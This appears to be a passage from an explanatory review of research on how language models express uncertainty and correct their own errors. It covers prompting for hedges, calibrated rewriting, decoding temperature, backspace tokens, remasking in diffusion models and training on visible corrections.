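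Both signals are more useful to software than to someone reading the prose. A marker flags a doubtful step but doesn't retract it. Score training changed the model's probabilities mainly at the confidence digits and left the surrounding text nearly unchanged, so a sentence could sound as sure as before even with a low score printed underneath it.

### Prompting and rewriting

Prompts can change how models express uncertainty without further training. *MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and found that simple instructions to express uncertainty raised faithfulness by up to 0.2. The exact wording of the instruction made little consistent difference. Letting GPT-4o mini use filler words to show doubt raised its score from 0.57 to 0.65, though worked examples with step-by-step reasoning did just as well.

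In the method the paper is named after, a language model writes a longer instruction for the model being tested. The instruction describes the tested model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and includes examples of language for expressing it. On one set of factual questions, the instruction raised GPT-4o mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Accuracy stayed roughly the same across the main tests.

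When the researchers removed the description telling a model that it has insight into itself but kept the examples of hedging, four models retained between half and three-quarters of the improvement. The description still helped, but the examples seem to matter at least as much.

Excluding ties, people preferred these answers to those produced with the simple instruction in 83% of comparisons. Readers therefore don't always penalise expressions of uncertainty, although both sets of answers came from models told to hedge, and people may have preferred the longer prompt's answers for other reasons. The results also depend on interpreting hedges as people do. Liu and Cohan found that a similar prompt made hedges harder to tell apart when they interpreted them by each model's own usage.

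A developer can also leave the model alone and edit its answer afterwards. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in four steps:

1. They estimate how confident the answer would sound to different readers, as an average μ and a measure of how much readers would agree.
2. They adjust μ using earlier answers whose correctness they know.
3. They search a list of hedging phrases for those that convey the adjusted confidence.
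4. Another language model rewrites the answer using those phrases.

The adjustment has the form

μ′ = σ(w · ln(μ / (1 − μ)) + b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and w and b come from the earlier answers. If w is 0.5 and b is −0.5 (invented values), an answer that sounds 90% sure should sound about 65% sure, and the rewriting model might add "probably".

When w is positive, this adjustment never changes which of two answers sounds surer. If a model states everything plainly, all its answers will get roughly the same hedge, so the hedges won't help readers tell which answers are wrong. Yeh and colleagues can also base the adjustment on token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers, which is more promising because it adds information to the wording.

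They report improvements of up to 58% in calibration and 66% in "faithfulness" across five families of models. Their "faithfulness" measures how much the truth would surprise a reader who believed the wording, not whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence. They also used language models to interpret the hedging phrases. If those interpretations cluster as tightly as the ones Belem and colleagues found, the method will underestimate how much human readers disagree.

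### Temperature and greedy selection

Decoding is the process of choosing tokens during generation. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, which is equivalent to using a temperature near zero. Temperature affects factual words and hedges in the same way, so it does not specifically control honesty.

Suppose a model must begin its answer with either a hedge or a plain statement. It gives the hedge a probability of 0.30 when it is sure of the answer and 0.45 when it is not. (The numbers are invented.) The temperature formula then gives these rates of hedging:

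| Decoding | Hedges when sure | Hedges when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 40% | 47% |
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 45% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 16% | 40% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |

Greedy selection hides the model's doubt completely here because the plain opening is always more probable. If the second probability were 0.55 instead of 0.45, the model would hedge every unsure answer and no sure ones under greedy selection. Temperature can strengthen or weaken a link between doubt and wording, but it can't create one. If the hedge had the same probability in both cases, the two rates in each row would be equal.

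*MetaFaith* used a temperature of 1 throughout and leaves the effect of other settings for later work. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a discouraging example of retraction in *Physics of Language Models*. At temperature 0, GPT-4o could still describe a wrong solution as correct after a user pointed to the line with the mistake. Always choosing the most probable word, as happens at temperature 0, avoids improbable wrong words but doesn't prevent errors to which the model gives the highest probability.

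Temperature scaling, which is different from sampling temperature, adjusts a model's confidence scores after it has answered and doesn't change the text. When Guo and colleagues applied a single adjustment to all of a model's scores, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.357 to 0.185, but 69% of the wrong answers still had confidence scores above 50%.

### Generation that can delete

A more direct way to let a model correct itself is to let it delete tokens it has already generated. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) added a backspace token to the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B. When the model chooses it, the software removes the previous token from the text and from the model's stored computations. The deleted mistake is no longer in the input, so the model can't treat it as evidence or build on it.

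Cundy and Ermon wanted to stop small errors from accumulating. If each token has a 1% chance of making the text unlike anything in the training data, only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of 100-token texts will avoid this. Ordinary training gives the model little guidance on how to continue from there, because its examples contain no such text. They therefore inserted random tokens into the training text, each followed by a backspace. They also used a training objective that penalised the model for producing sequences unlike real text.

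The new objective mattered more than the backspace. On a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, ordinary training scored 0.85, adding only the backspace scored 0.84, and the full method scored 0.91. The full method also did better on arithmetic in unusual number bases.

In four arithmetic examples with planted wrong digits, the model deleted the mistake every time. According to the paper's caption, three of the final answers were correct, but the printed results show two. In one of the failures, the model erased a wrong first digit and then produced 4417 instead of 4407. As in the experiments on retraction, detecting an error was easier than correcting it.

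Ye and colleagues achieved something similar without a backspace. They trained small models on artificial maths problems whose solutions a program could check. The models usually went wrong by starting to calculate a quantity before working out the numbers it depended on. A probe of the hidden states could often detect this mistake just after the model named the quantity. When it did, the software deleted the sentence and had the model try again, up to ten times per solution, and accuracy improved.

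The timing resembles that in Levelt's recordings, where speakers mostly stopped as soon as they noticed trouble. But here the probe and the software stopped the model, which would otherwise have continued the calculation.

### Filling in text and masking it again

Diffusion language models do not have to write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, called masks, and predicts a token for every mask at once. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the software keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, turns the rest back into masks, and repeats until no masks remain.

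In the basic method for masked diffusion language models, a token never changes once the software has kept it. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) notes that this leaves the models no explicit way to correct themselves. Early choices are the riskiest, because the model makes them when most of the text is still blank. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) addresses this by letting the model mask earlier tokens again and predict them with more context.

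The model then needs a way to decide which tokens to reconsider. One method, set out in *NAVIRA* (2026), trains the model to estimate for each position i

P(yᵢ is correct | the rest of the text, with position i masked)

where yᵢ is the current token, and makes low-scoring tokens candidates for masking. Suppose the model first fills in "The Stanley Cup is a lacrosse trophy" and later adds "awarded by the National Hockey League". "Lacrosse" now fits badly with the rest, so it should get a low score, and the next prediction may be "hockey".

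If the later words had been "awarded by the National Lacrosse League", the same mistake would have fitted well and probably survived. In training, a token is "correct" if it matches the original text, but during generation the model can score a token only by how well it fits the surrounding text. Masking tokens again should therefore be better at removing contradictions than at removing false claims that agree with each other.

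Researchers also disagree about whether masking is the best way to revise. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* replaces one token directly with another, on the grounds that an extra masking step may make correction less efficient. *Targeted Remasking* instead turns doubtful tokens back into masks. Both methods are meant to improve the final text, and nothing in them makes the model more likely to write "probably" or "I was wrong".

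### Training on visible corrections

Ye and colleagues also wrote training solutions in which some steps were wrong and were corrected immediately, along the lines of "A gives B, oh I made a mistake, actually A gives C". Like one of nostalgebraist's commenters, they suspected that ordinary training text contains too few such examples.

Models trained on solutions with inserted errors mostly wrote correct steps, even when about half of the steps in the training solutions contained an error, and they corrected themselves on the rare occasions when they went wrong. They also solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text.

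Ye and colleagues found that corrections introduced late in training worked only if they adjusted the whole model and had enough examples. When they first trained a model on error-free solutions and then used corrections to adjust a small part of it, accuracy hardly improved. Detecting errors needed only a very light adjustment, so they conclude that correcting an error is a different skill.

This seems to conflict with Tsui's experiment, in which fine-tuning on 5,306 short traces greatly reduced Llama's blind spot. The models' earlier training may explain the difference. Llama had already learned from a large, varied collection of text, which must have included some people correcting themselves, while Ye and colleagues' models had seen only perfect solutions to one kind of problem. The measures also differed, since Ye and colleagues counted how many problems a model solved overall and Tsui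 measured how often a model recovered from a planted error.

Perfect examples of errors and corrections are hard to collect, so Ye and colleagues also made imitations from correct solutions, which were easier to produce. They copied a later step to an earlier point as a false start, then followed it with the step that belonged there. Training on these imitations worked nearly as well as training on the perfect examples, which suggests that the model benefits from practice in abandoning one line of work for another, even when the first isn't strictly false.

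A model that cannot delete its words corrects itself much as a speaker does, because the reader sees both the error and the correction. A model with a backspace works more like a writer at a keyboard. Its finished text may contain fewer errors, but it doesn't show which claims were once in doubt. Counting retractions in that text would miss every correction made by deletion. To compare the model's corrections with a person's, researchers would need a record of every deletion, like the keystroke logs used to study how people write.
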